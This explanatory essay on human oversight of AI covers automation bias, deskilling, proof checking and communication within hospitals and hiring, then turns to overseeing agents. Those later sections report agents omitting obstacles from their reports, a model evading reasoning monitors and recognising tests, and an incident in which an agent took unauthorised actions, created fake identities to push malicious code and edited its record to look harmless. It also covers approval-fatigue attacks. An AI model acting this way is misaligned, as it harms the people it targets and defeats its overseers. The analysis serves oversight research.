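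The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave 69.5 for the first and 51 for the second.

The doctors' own treatment decisions may have misled them. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of the first group received the drug. A doctor who compared the two groups without separating treated from untreated patients would think the labels were right.

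This cannot explain the second experiment, in which 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug. The 118 doctors who took part should have rated its effectiveness at zero, but they gave 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who know nothing else about a disease may be right to defer to a classification system, as their training usually encourages them to do. This is a reasonable defence of how they treated the patients, but a weaker one of their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. A safety officer could have found both errors by counting the same 60 results in a table.

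### Checking an AI that is usually right

Overseers who do not know the subject can still question the AI or look things up. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of how well this works when people know that an AI is usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people answered questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions, each with two possible answers, and could discuss them with GPT-3.5, which was right on three of the four. On their own, people chose the right answer 55% of the time, little better than guessing. After the discussion, they were right 71% of the time. They would have scored 75% by simply adopting the model's answers.

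Each person faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 still got it right. In 20 of these cases, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. People who had first read the model's arguments for both answers did better on the questions it got wrong, although their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Spotting a contradiction requires no knowledge of surgery or law, so it suits an overseer who isn't an expert. But it fails if the model is consistently wrong, and Recchia and colleagues warn that future models may give overseers fewer such opportunities.

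In the second study, people had more time and could use outside sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Those who saw only the answer scored 74%, and those who also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up scored 73%.

Doing their own research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suspect that people who confirmed one claim in an answer became more confident in its conclusion. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study. The group was too small to prove much, but its results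 suggest that seeing the answer first may hold back a capable researcher.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people working with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that people had probably answered the questions they knew and adopted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only if people know things the model doesn't, and today's models know far more than those in any of these experiments.

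### Skills that fade without practice

Overseers can also lose knowledge they once had. In *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses industrial plants and gives some examples from aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation takes away the practice its supervisor needs. An operator who only watches an automatic process gradually loses the fine timing of manual control. He also finds it harder to recall what he knows about the plant, because people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often. Yet he has to take over when something has gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

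Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this practice, since people understand and remember little of a theory they have never applied. She also reported a concern that automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, train on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the largest investment in training, because their operators would have the fewest chances to intervene.

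A radiologist who reads every scan herself keeps practising, even if an AI reads them too. If she read only the scans the AI flagged, she would get less practice and see far fewer of the normal scans that teach a reader what normal looks like.

The best-known evidence that this happens with medical AI comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Doctors there started using an AI that marks possible polyps during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel), but still did some examinations without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) explains that Budzyń and colleagues compared the unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found a cancer or an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for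 the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The patients in the two periods differed, but one known difference is that the second period included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that would make a fall less likely. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. Venet Osmani, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once the AI was in use, so the doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

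Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
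|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. Some of them performed few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss or gain.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during a period when they also used the AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would reassure a doctor who gives up the AI more than an overseer who works with it every day and has to manage alone when it fails. In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* still counted the Polish study as the only direct evidence of deskilling in clinical practice. Neither study followed doctors who had trained with AI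 from the start, the group Bainbridge's argument gives most reason to worry about.

### When the system knows more than anyone available

Bainbridge also described a problem that practice cannot solve. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, nobody on the staff is in a good position to judge those decisions. She called this an "impossible task" for the human monitor.

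Mathematicians can use software to check a proof even if nobody can follow the argument. In Lean, a proof assistant, the author writes a claim and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how researchers used the AI assistant Claude Code to help write Lean proofs about system identification, the construction of mathematical models from measured data. The researchers reviewed the formal statements themselves, because the kernel does not check whether a statement matches what its author meant.

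*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the danger with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. This means that there is one point in the set where the function is at least as large as at every other point. Reversing the order of "there is" and "every" gives a different claim, that for every point in the set there is some point where the function is at least as large. That is true of any function, because each point can be paired with itself. Lean would accept a proof of it, and a reader who looked only at the theorem's name and the successful check would think the computer had verified something important.

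An AI often also writes the formal statement, and it frequently makes such mistakes. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Lean accepted one AI system's statements as well formed in 87.2% of cases, but only 57.7% met the researchers' standard for matching the original's meaning.

Translation can also hide the error an overseer is looking for. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that turns students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean would not compile the step as written, so the AI corrected the mistake, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning.

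Checking the statement still requires mathematical knowledge. The overseer has to read the assumptions, the conclusion and any new definitions, and judge whether they match the theorem she had in mind. But this may be a page of text, while the proof runs to hundreds of pages. She can be sure that a result is true without being able to find or even understand the proof.

### Why medicine and hiring have no such certificate

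A proof checker needs only the assumptions and rules it is given, but no set of rules can establish with certainty, from the pixels of a scan, whether a patient has a bleed inside her head. A program could certify something narrower, such as that a dose follows the hospital's formula, but not that the formula is right for this patient.

Medicine has some checks that don't require anyone to understand the AI. When an endoscopist removes a polyp that the AI marked, a pathologist can examine the tissue to establish whether it was an adenoma, and therefore whether the AI was right about that polyp. This doesn't help with polyps that both the AI and the endoscopist missed. For those, the hospital has only detection rates over many patients, which can show that the system is probably missing too much but not which patients had polyps that were missed.

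Hiring is harder still, because people disagree about what makes someone the best candidate. A program could verify that an applicant holds a required licence, but not that she will be good at the job. The municipality eventually learns how the people it hired turned out but not how the people it rejected would have done, so a scoring tool could turn away good candidates for years without leaving any evidence of it. The municipality could get some evidence by interviewing a few randomly chosen candidates from below the cut-off, provided the interviewers know the work well enough to recognise someone who could do it.

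## Communication between engineers, professionals and managers

An interviewer who can recognise a good candidate probably doesn't know how often the tool that scores candidates is wrong, and the engineer who knows that may never meet a candidate. Similarly, in a hospital, an engineer or analyst can calculate how often a bleeding detector misses each type of bleed, while the radiologist knows which misses endanger patients. A manager, perhaps after asking a lawyer, knows who may restrict the tool or stop using it.

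Suppose an analyst finds that the tool missed six of eight chronic subdural haematomas and reports this as "sensitivity 0.25, n = 8". The radiologist needs to know that a clean result means little for an elderly patient who fell three weeks ago, and the manager needs to know that the hospital should not rely on clean results to send such patients home. Someone has to turn the analyst's figure into this advice, but doing so may not be part of anyone's job.

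### Words with several meanings

Even the word "sensitivity" can mislead, because it has one meaning in medicine, another in signal detection theory and a third in banking, where a sensitivity analysis shows how much a model's output changes when its inputs change slightly.

Misunderstandings about "accuracy" are harder to notice because people think they know what the word means. The Geneva figures imply that the bleeding detector was correct on roughly 93% of all scans. A radiologist who hears "93% accurate" may conclude that 93% of flags are correct, but only 73% were. A manager may be impressed by 93%, although a tool that never flagged anything would have been correct on about 85% of scans, the share that showed no bleed.

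People in different roles also assess different risks. In Gaube and colleagues' example about head CT scans, the radiologist considers immediate harm to a patient, the safety team considers repeated or widespread harm, and compliance officers consider regulatory breaches and unacceptable large-scale risks. The radiologist could see one missed bleed as a grave risk, while the safety team sees too little evidence of a pattern and the compliance officer sees no breach. If the radiologist reports only "a serious risk", the others may not understand what she wants them to do.

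A correct document can still be of little use to readers from another profession. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from ordinary medicine. Intermountain Health Care, a US hospital group, cut its rate of pressure sores by 80% after it reduced 30 pages of guidelines to two simple measures, which someone had to know the subject well to choose.

### Explanations for engineers

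Explanation tools could help engineers share what they know about a model, but early studies found that engineers mostly used them for their own work. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use such tools, and around 30 described how their organisations had used them.

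Most explanations went to engineers, who used them to find faults in a model before release. Of eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues list, five served engineers and three served professionals such as loan officers and content moderators. One researcher said that senior staff had promoted explainability strongly, but that it was sometimes treated as a formality.

One organisation wanted to show drivers how an insurer priced people similar to them. Its engineers used a method that finds the past cases with the most influence on a prediction. Many of these were highly unusual drivers who influenced everybody's result. The method had worked as intended, but a customer would have expected to see drivers like herself.

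The interviews may exaggerate how far engineers dominated the use of explanations. The interviewees were executives, researchers, engineers and professors, so any account of what loan officers did with an explanation was second-hand. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a later one-day workshop that brought together academics, industry experts, legal scholars and policymakers to develop a shared language for explainability.

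Engineers can misread explanations too, and may then pass the mistake on to the people they advise. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes two studies of this. Six interviews first identified common problems in data scientists' work. In the first study, 11 data scientists at a large technology company each used one of two explanation tools to examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

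The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average. For example, the researchers had set the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One didn't know why 38 mattered so much but accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it". Participants' average confidence in understanding the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

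The second study was a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, which made the least important features appear the most important. These respondents had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Few respondents in either group could accurately describe what the charts showed.

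The studies by Bhatt, Kaur and their colleagues are now old, and they mostly concern simpler models than those behind today's chatbots and agents. A later experiment suggests that the problem has persisted. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) tested 119 machine learning practitioners. With explanation tools, they spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, meaning that people with limited time and attention tend to settle for an answer that seems good enough.

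### Sepsis Watch at Duke

At Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, nurses had to make an AI system's output usable for doctors. The system, Sepsis Watch, grew out of a 2016 proposal by front-line physicians and is separate from Epic's sepsis model. According to Sendak and colleagues, who developed it, Sepsis Watch estimates emergency department patients' risk of sepsis. A nurse checks the results on an iPad and phones the responsible physician about any patient at high risk. If the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse follows the case until treatment is complete.

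The designers planned the phone call but did not foresee how much work it would take to make the call useful. In Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins call this "repair work", because the new tool had disrupted the usual relations between staff. Nurses were now telling doctors which patients might need attention, based on risk scores from a system that neither could explain. They had to work around the professional hierarchy and choose how to present the scores. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk about the project, describes how they drew on their clinical expertise and knowledge of the team's schedules, and gauged physicians' moods.

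Some doctors responded to the system with indifference or suspicion, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. When they asked why it had flagged a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer. A display listing the system's reasons would have given her something to tell them, but a persuasive list could also make it harder for doctors to resist the system when it is wrong.

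Sendak and colleagues gave explanations a lower priority because doctors already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work. Doctors know how often the tests are wrong, and regulators check that they are reliable. Sepsis also has no agreed definition, and experts who review the same cases often disagree about who has it. The team therefore tried to earn trust by documenting the system and testing it on Duke's own patients. The laboratory comparison is a good argument for giving doctors error rates before explanations. But that argument depends on someone checking the AI as carefully as regulators check laboratories, and the team acknowledged that regulation of machine learning in medicine was still at an early stage.

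The evidence on the nurses' work comes from one hospital, where an anthropologist conducted 27 interviews and observed for more than 30 hours. Elish also co-wrote the developers' account, so the two accounts are not fully independent. They document the nurses' work well but cannot show how much it helped patients. In a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, Royer (2020) points out that any gains may have come from the nurses' reminder calls rather than the system's alerts. If so, a hospital that bought the software without paying for the nurses' time would miss most of the benefit.

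### A template for dividing the work

At Duke, the nurse saw the warning but the physician decided on treatment. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework, with its cycle of monitoring and intervention, into a template to make such divisions explicit. The template covers who watches a system, what they know, which signs they look for, what they may do and whom they tell. They tried it on four cases, and the table shows how the power to act is divided in each.

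| Case | Who watches individual outputs | What that person may do | What requires somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Hiring manager | Ignore a score and assess the applicant herself | Stopping the scoring module: technician or compliance officer |
| Air traffic control | Controller | Override advice or temporarily disable an AI function | Retraining a model: AI developers |
| Insulin delivery | Patient or carer | Override a dose or switch off the automation | Changing basic therapy settings: clinician; updating the software: manufacturer |
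| Head CT diagnosis | Radiologist | Override the tool and alert other doctors | Restricting or suspending the tool: senior radiologists and safety teams |

A warning may not reach the people in the last column. In the hiring case, an AI transcribes applicants' recorded interviews and scores their suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager who notices the problem can ignore the affected scores, but the AI will keep scoring other applicants the same way until she tells someone with the authority to stop it.

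When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles and decision thresholds for hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. In the completed template, both the technician and the compliance officer may stop the scoring module at their own discretion. The technician might report a worrying gap between groups and wait for the compliance officer to decide whether it is unfair, while the compliance officer might assume that the technician would already have stopped the module if the gap were serious. The employer could prevent this by naming one of them to decide and setting a deadline.

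People from different disciplines may disagree about who counts as an overseer. The template, which originated at a 2025 seminar, treats a patient with an insulin pump as one. But in the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the AI Act does not require private end users to carry out oversight. A manufacturer's lawyer and its engineers could therefore name different overseers for the same product.

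Gaube and colleagues report that answering the template's questions in detail required people who work directly with the AI, technical experts, and experts in AI governance and ethics. A small municipality may not employ all of them. The trials were also paper exercises in which co-authors who knew each field filled in the template, and nobody tested whether using it reduces harm. The hiring case suggests that the template can help people notice a gap in responsibilities, but an organisation could fill in every box without closing the gap.

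### Better relationships or better interfaces

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends largely on the relationships among the professionals who use an AI system, and on their relationships with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. She accepts that the system's design also matters, but thinks the AI Act's rules and much of the research focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. In her view, professionals develop expertise by working with others, so an overseer who stops consulting colleagues will gradually become worse at the job.

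She worries that AI systems will reduce this contact, because professionals have less reason to ask a colleague when an answer looks certain. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. She plausibly extends this result to overseers, but gives no direct evidence that professionals who consult each other less also catch fewer AI errors.

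In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists working alone recognised bad advice better than doctors with less training in reading X-rays, so Banks goes too far when she suggests that expertise exists only in relation to other people and the setting. A radiologist on a night shift with nobody to ask keeps most of her skill, but she lacks information that other people have, such as whether the tool has changed since last week.

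Good interfaces can supply much of that information. In the hiring case, a warning about transcription errors would save the manager from calling a technician about each applicant. The choice of display also matters. In the survey of 197 people, users of one explanation tool read its charts more accurately and found the task less demanding than users of the other. An interface is also available at night, and a nurse can use it without having to judge whether a doctor is willing to listen.

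But an interface can show only what somebody has thought to include. Engineers and radiologists have to talk to decide which error rates to show beside a flag, and talk again when the tool or the patients change. A display also can't settle who has the authority to suspend the system. None of these studies compares better displays with better communication in the same workplace, so they can't show which a hospital should pay for first.

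If the hospital already knows that the tool overlooks older bleeds, it should put a warning on the screen rather than rely on colleagues to mention it. But if a radiologist sees five strange false alarms in one evening, there may be no warning for that yet. She needs to reach an engineer who can check whether the software has changed, and a manager who can suspend the tool while the engineer investigates. The hospital could put both phone numbers on the screen.

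## Overseeing agents: long records, little time and reports written by the system

Someone who suspects that an AI agent has gone wrong may have to find the mistake among hundreds of steps, whereas a radiologist who reports five strange false alarms to an engineer can show him the five scans. Suppose an agent takes 400 steps in 20 minutes and logs all of them. At 15 seconds per entry, reading the log would take an hour and 40 minutes, five times as long as the agent took to do the work.

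An agent's log may contain the model's written reasoning, the tools it chose, the inputs it gave them and its exchanges with other programs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that this material is dense, appears quickly and sits in several components that can change or disappear. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. An overseer who reads the log the next morning may be too late to stop the agent from deleting a file or sending an email. Reading the agent's own summary could save her time, but she would then be relying on the system she is supposed to check.

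### How developers oversee coding agents

Software developers were among the first professionals to work with agents every day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for an hour each in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents daily. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight.

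| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Limited the agent's autonomy, listed things it must never delete, wrote standing instructions about the project | They knew little about how the agent reasoned, and sometimes another team had set it up |
| Planning with the agent | Revised its plan, split the work into small pieces, wrote the crucial lines themselves | They could not tell in advance how much detail it needed |
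| Monitoring during the work | Glanced at logs or reasoning, stopped runs that took unusually long | The agent's account could differ from its actions, and correcting it midway often failed |
| Review afterwards | Compared old and new code, ran tests, asked another model to judge the result | They had to understand code they had not written, and check it again after every fix |

Most of the developers never deliberately watched an agent work. They gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so they could wait for the result. When they stepped in, they had few useful options. One developer found that redirecting an agent did not get it back on track, and that the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

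The developers gave much more of their attention to review. One who wanted to change a font size spent quite a while finding where the agent had set it. Another read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how the code worked. Others checked prototypes much less strictly, which seems reasonable when a mistake would only spoil a demonstration.

Dhanorkar and colleagues also found four shortcuts that made reviewing faster. Some developers checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. Some skimmed the summary and the names of the new functions. When the work involved an unfamiliar programming language or library, some trusted the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

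The remaining shortcut was to treat passed tests as proof that the code was correct. A test covers only the cases its author thought of, and often the agent writes the tests too. If a shop wants a $10 discount applied before tax and the agent misunderstands, it may write code that applies the discount after tax and a test that expects the same wrong total, so the test will pass. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. This resembles checking the statement of a theorem and leaving the proof to Lean, except that tests, unlike a proof, don't cover every case.

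Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. That helps if the agents make different mistakes, but models can make the same ones. Fang and colleagues ran five models alongside a bleeding detector, and all five agreed with nearly a quarter of its errors.

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that the shortcuts are necessary because the systems produce more than anyone can read. Nobody counted the errors that got through, so the interviews can't show how many there were. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at the researchers' company, and most had generous budgets and good tools. Agents have improved since 2025 and probably make fewer simple mistakes, but people now give them longer tasks, so a quick look at the result covers a smaller share of what the agent did.

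### When more approvals mean less oversight

An overseer can have the agent ask permission before each step that might do harm, instead of reading a long log. Many agents already work this way, and their users approve so many requests that they stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both call it a core vulnerability. It also describes work at Google DeepMind on attacks that would deliberately tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

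*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary safeguards. Under the first, the reviewer receives only five requests and reads each carefully. Under the second, every action needs approval, and by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer is clicking "approve" without looking, so a malicious action gets through. The paper concludes that the safest number of requests is lower than the maximum.

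Suppose an agent plans 1,000 actions, five of them harmful. A filter selects the 50 it scores as riskiest, including four of the harmful ones, and the overseer is asked to approve only those. If she catches 90% of the harmful actions she sees, she stops 3.6 on average. If she is asked to approve all 1,000 and catches only 30%, she stops 1.5. Asking her about everything would be safer only if she caught more than 72% of the harmful actions. At 30 seconds per request, reviewing all 1,000 would take her more than eight hours, compared with 25 minutes for the shorter list.

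These numbers are invented, and measurements from real workplaces would be more useful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and its evidence on agents is mostly developers' own accounts and early studies. It takes several of its examples from the 17 interviews and shares an author with that study, so the two are not independent. Its argument that people tire of repetitive approvals is still strong, because research on older kinds of automation found the same problem.

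The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful review even less likely. This is plausible, but the paper does not show that it has happened to any particular agent.

A person judges the results a search engine returns, but has to authorise an agent's actions while it works. The paper gives this difference in reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Some of the developers did adapt, by splitting tasks into pieces small enough to check. Doing this gives up some of an agent's appeal, so a company in a hurry may not allow it.

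### What an agent leaves out of its report

A summary can mislead by leaving things out, even if every sentence in it is true. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

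Fewer omissions make a report more useful, but the overseer still can't tell which reports are incomplete. Suppose an agent meets a serious obstacle in 20% of its tasks and mentions half of them. If its report mentions no obstacle, there is an 11% chance that it met one. If it mentions 80% of them, the chance falls to just under 5%. In the earlier example, an overseer should intervene when the chance of an error is above 10%, so she should check a report that mentions no problems in the first case but not in the second. To know which rate applies to her agent, she needs somebody to have compared a sample of its reports with what happened.

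*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research on worse cases, in which agents that could not finish a task presented unsupported results, substituted another source for one they could not open, or made up a file. Agents can also misreport what a tool returned. When several agents work together, one may fail to pass on information that another needs. The final summary will then omit that information, even if the agent writing it reported everything it had.

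A model's written reasoning often gives an overseer useful clues, because the model may do part of its work there, but it is an incomplete record of what produced the answer. When researchers added a hint to a question, models that followed the hint often didn't mention it in their reasoning. One of the developers interviewed estimated that his agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded just as confident then as when it was right.

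Companies also use automated monitors that read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitors better than its predecessor. The model also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, so its behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to its behaviour at work. An overseer can reasonably investigate when the reasoning is alarming, but reassuring reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

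### A robot that knows the shelf is broken

An agent that shares its overseer's goals may still not warn her of a danger if it expects her to ignore the warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models this problem as a contextual bandit, in which a decision-maker faces a series of situations that do not depend on earlier choices. This simplification lets Tong calculate exactly when an AI should ask for oversight and when a person should provide it.

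In his example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. If the shelf is sound, the retrieval is worth 430 on average. If a bracket is broken, the stack will probably fall, and the average result is a loss of 840. The robot's sensors detect whether the bracket is broken. The operator can't see the bracket and knows only that 30% of such retrievals are hazardous. Her expected payoff from letting the robot proceed is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Stopping it would yield zero, so she lets it proceed.

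The robot can pause and ask her, but the lost time reduces the payoff by 100. The table shows the average payoff for an operator who would want to stop a hazardous retrieval.

| What the robot does | What the operator does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | Has no chance to stop it | 49 |
| Asks only when the bracket is broken | Ignores the request | 19 |
| Asks every time | Lets it proceed | −51 |
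| Asks only when the bracket is broken | Stops it | 271 |

If the operator treats a request as a formality, she will rely on her original 30% estimate of the hazard and approve. The robot can predict this, so asking would only waste time. It makes the retrieval without asking, even though it knows the bracket is broken. Tong calls these cases a "slab" of avoidable harm. With these payoffs, the slab includes every case where the operator thinks a hazard is less than about 34% likely and the robot's estimate of the chance that she would want to stop a hazardous retrieval is above 12%.

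A credible signal removes the problem. If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken, she can infer from a request that the retrieval will lose 840 on average, and she stops it. Her original estimate of the risk no longer matters, and she doesn't need to understand brackets or read the sensor data, because the request contains the information she was missing.

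The third row of the table shows why a request that appears every time is useless. It occurs equally often with sound and broken brackets, so it leaves the risk at 30%. Requests must be even more selective when hazards are rare. If only 1% of retrievals were hazardous and the robot asked about all of those, it could also ask about at most roughly 2% of the safe ones. Above that, so many requests would be false alarms that the operator would do better to let the robot proceed.

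She could also learn from experience, but only after an accident. In this example, nine in ten retrievals with a broken bracket end in a fallen stack or a dropped item, and none do with a sound bracket, so she would soon become suspicious. Tong also considers a robot that asks even though it expects her to ignore the first request, because she will then take the next one seriously. This can be worthwhile if the robot has enough similar retrievals ahead of it.

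Tong proves these results for a robot that knows the condition of the shelf and shares the operator's goals. Real agents can be mistaken about their own proposals, and the omissions OpenAI found suggest that they don't always report what they know. A partly reliable signal still helps. If the robot asked about only half of the broken brackets, chosen at random, the average payoff would be 160, well above 49. The model doesn't show that this benefit holds for an agent that would rather finish its task than have the operator stop it, because that agent might stay silent about the hazards that would lead her to intervene.

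### The incident of 28 July 2026

In July 2026 an agent concealed what it was doing and argued with the people who challenged it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people and organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

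In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged the model's behaviour severe.

The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation, so for up to three days staff could have stopped the agent but did not know they had reason to. AISI later reconstructed the events from the transcripts, using automated scans and expert analysis.

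The people who stopped the malicious code had never seen those transcripts. Reuters (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas looking for projects to contribute to, raised the alarm. He thought he was dealing with a human hacker. The agent replied through two accounts, insisting from both that the code was harmless, and Demir told Reuters that its arguments made him doubt himself.

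Demir had several sources of information that the agent did not control. The proposed code was public, so he could read it instead of relying on the agent's description. AISI adds that a member of the public, presumably Demir, opened the code in an isolated environment where it could do no damage. He also asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot, which confirmed his suspicion. The project's maintainer then had Demir's warning as well as the agent's assurances, and rejected the change.

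Demir could determine whether the code was malicious without knowing who had written it or why. The same agent produced both of the seemingly independent accounts that contradicted him, so the second added nothing to the first. The chatbot, Claude, was a better second opinion because it had no task that depended on getting the code approved, although it came from the same company as the agent's model and related models may share blind spots.

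One success does not show how often reviewers would catch such an attempt. The maintainer might have accepted the code if a student had not happened to look at that project that week. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It also warns that the test conditions were unusual, that some tasks had misleading instructions, and that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

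### Better approvals, outside evidence and undoing mistakes

A deployer can reduce approval fatigue by deciding in advance which actions an agent may take alone. It might let a coding agent edit files in one project but require permission to delete data, spend money or contact anyone outside the company. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes at once, so the overseer can judge how they fit together. Some requests should let the overseer do more than approve or reject an action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can hand control back to a person, who can change the details of an action or add missing context before it goes ahead.

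These limits work only if someone foresees which permissions are dangerous. AISI gave its agents internet access to download tools and did not anticipate that they would use it to target real people. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models became more capable. Deployers therefore have to review an agent's permissions whenever the model changes, even if the task stays the same.

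Even with better approvals, the overseer still depends on the agent's description of what she is approving. She can check that description against the changed files, the bank's record of a payment or a test that somebody else wrote. A program can also compare the agent's summary with the raw log and flag differences, so she doesn't have to read all 400 steps. The log has to be stored where the agent can't alter it. When people challenged the agent in the AISI test, it edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless.

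Automated searches of logs need checking too. After four other incidents, in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic ran a scan for similar cases. The scan found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This result is encouraging, but a scan that missed nearly half of such incidents would still have about a 5% to 10% chance of finding all four.

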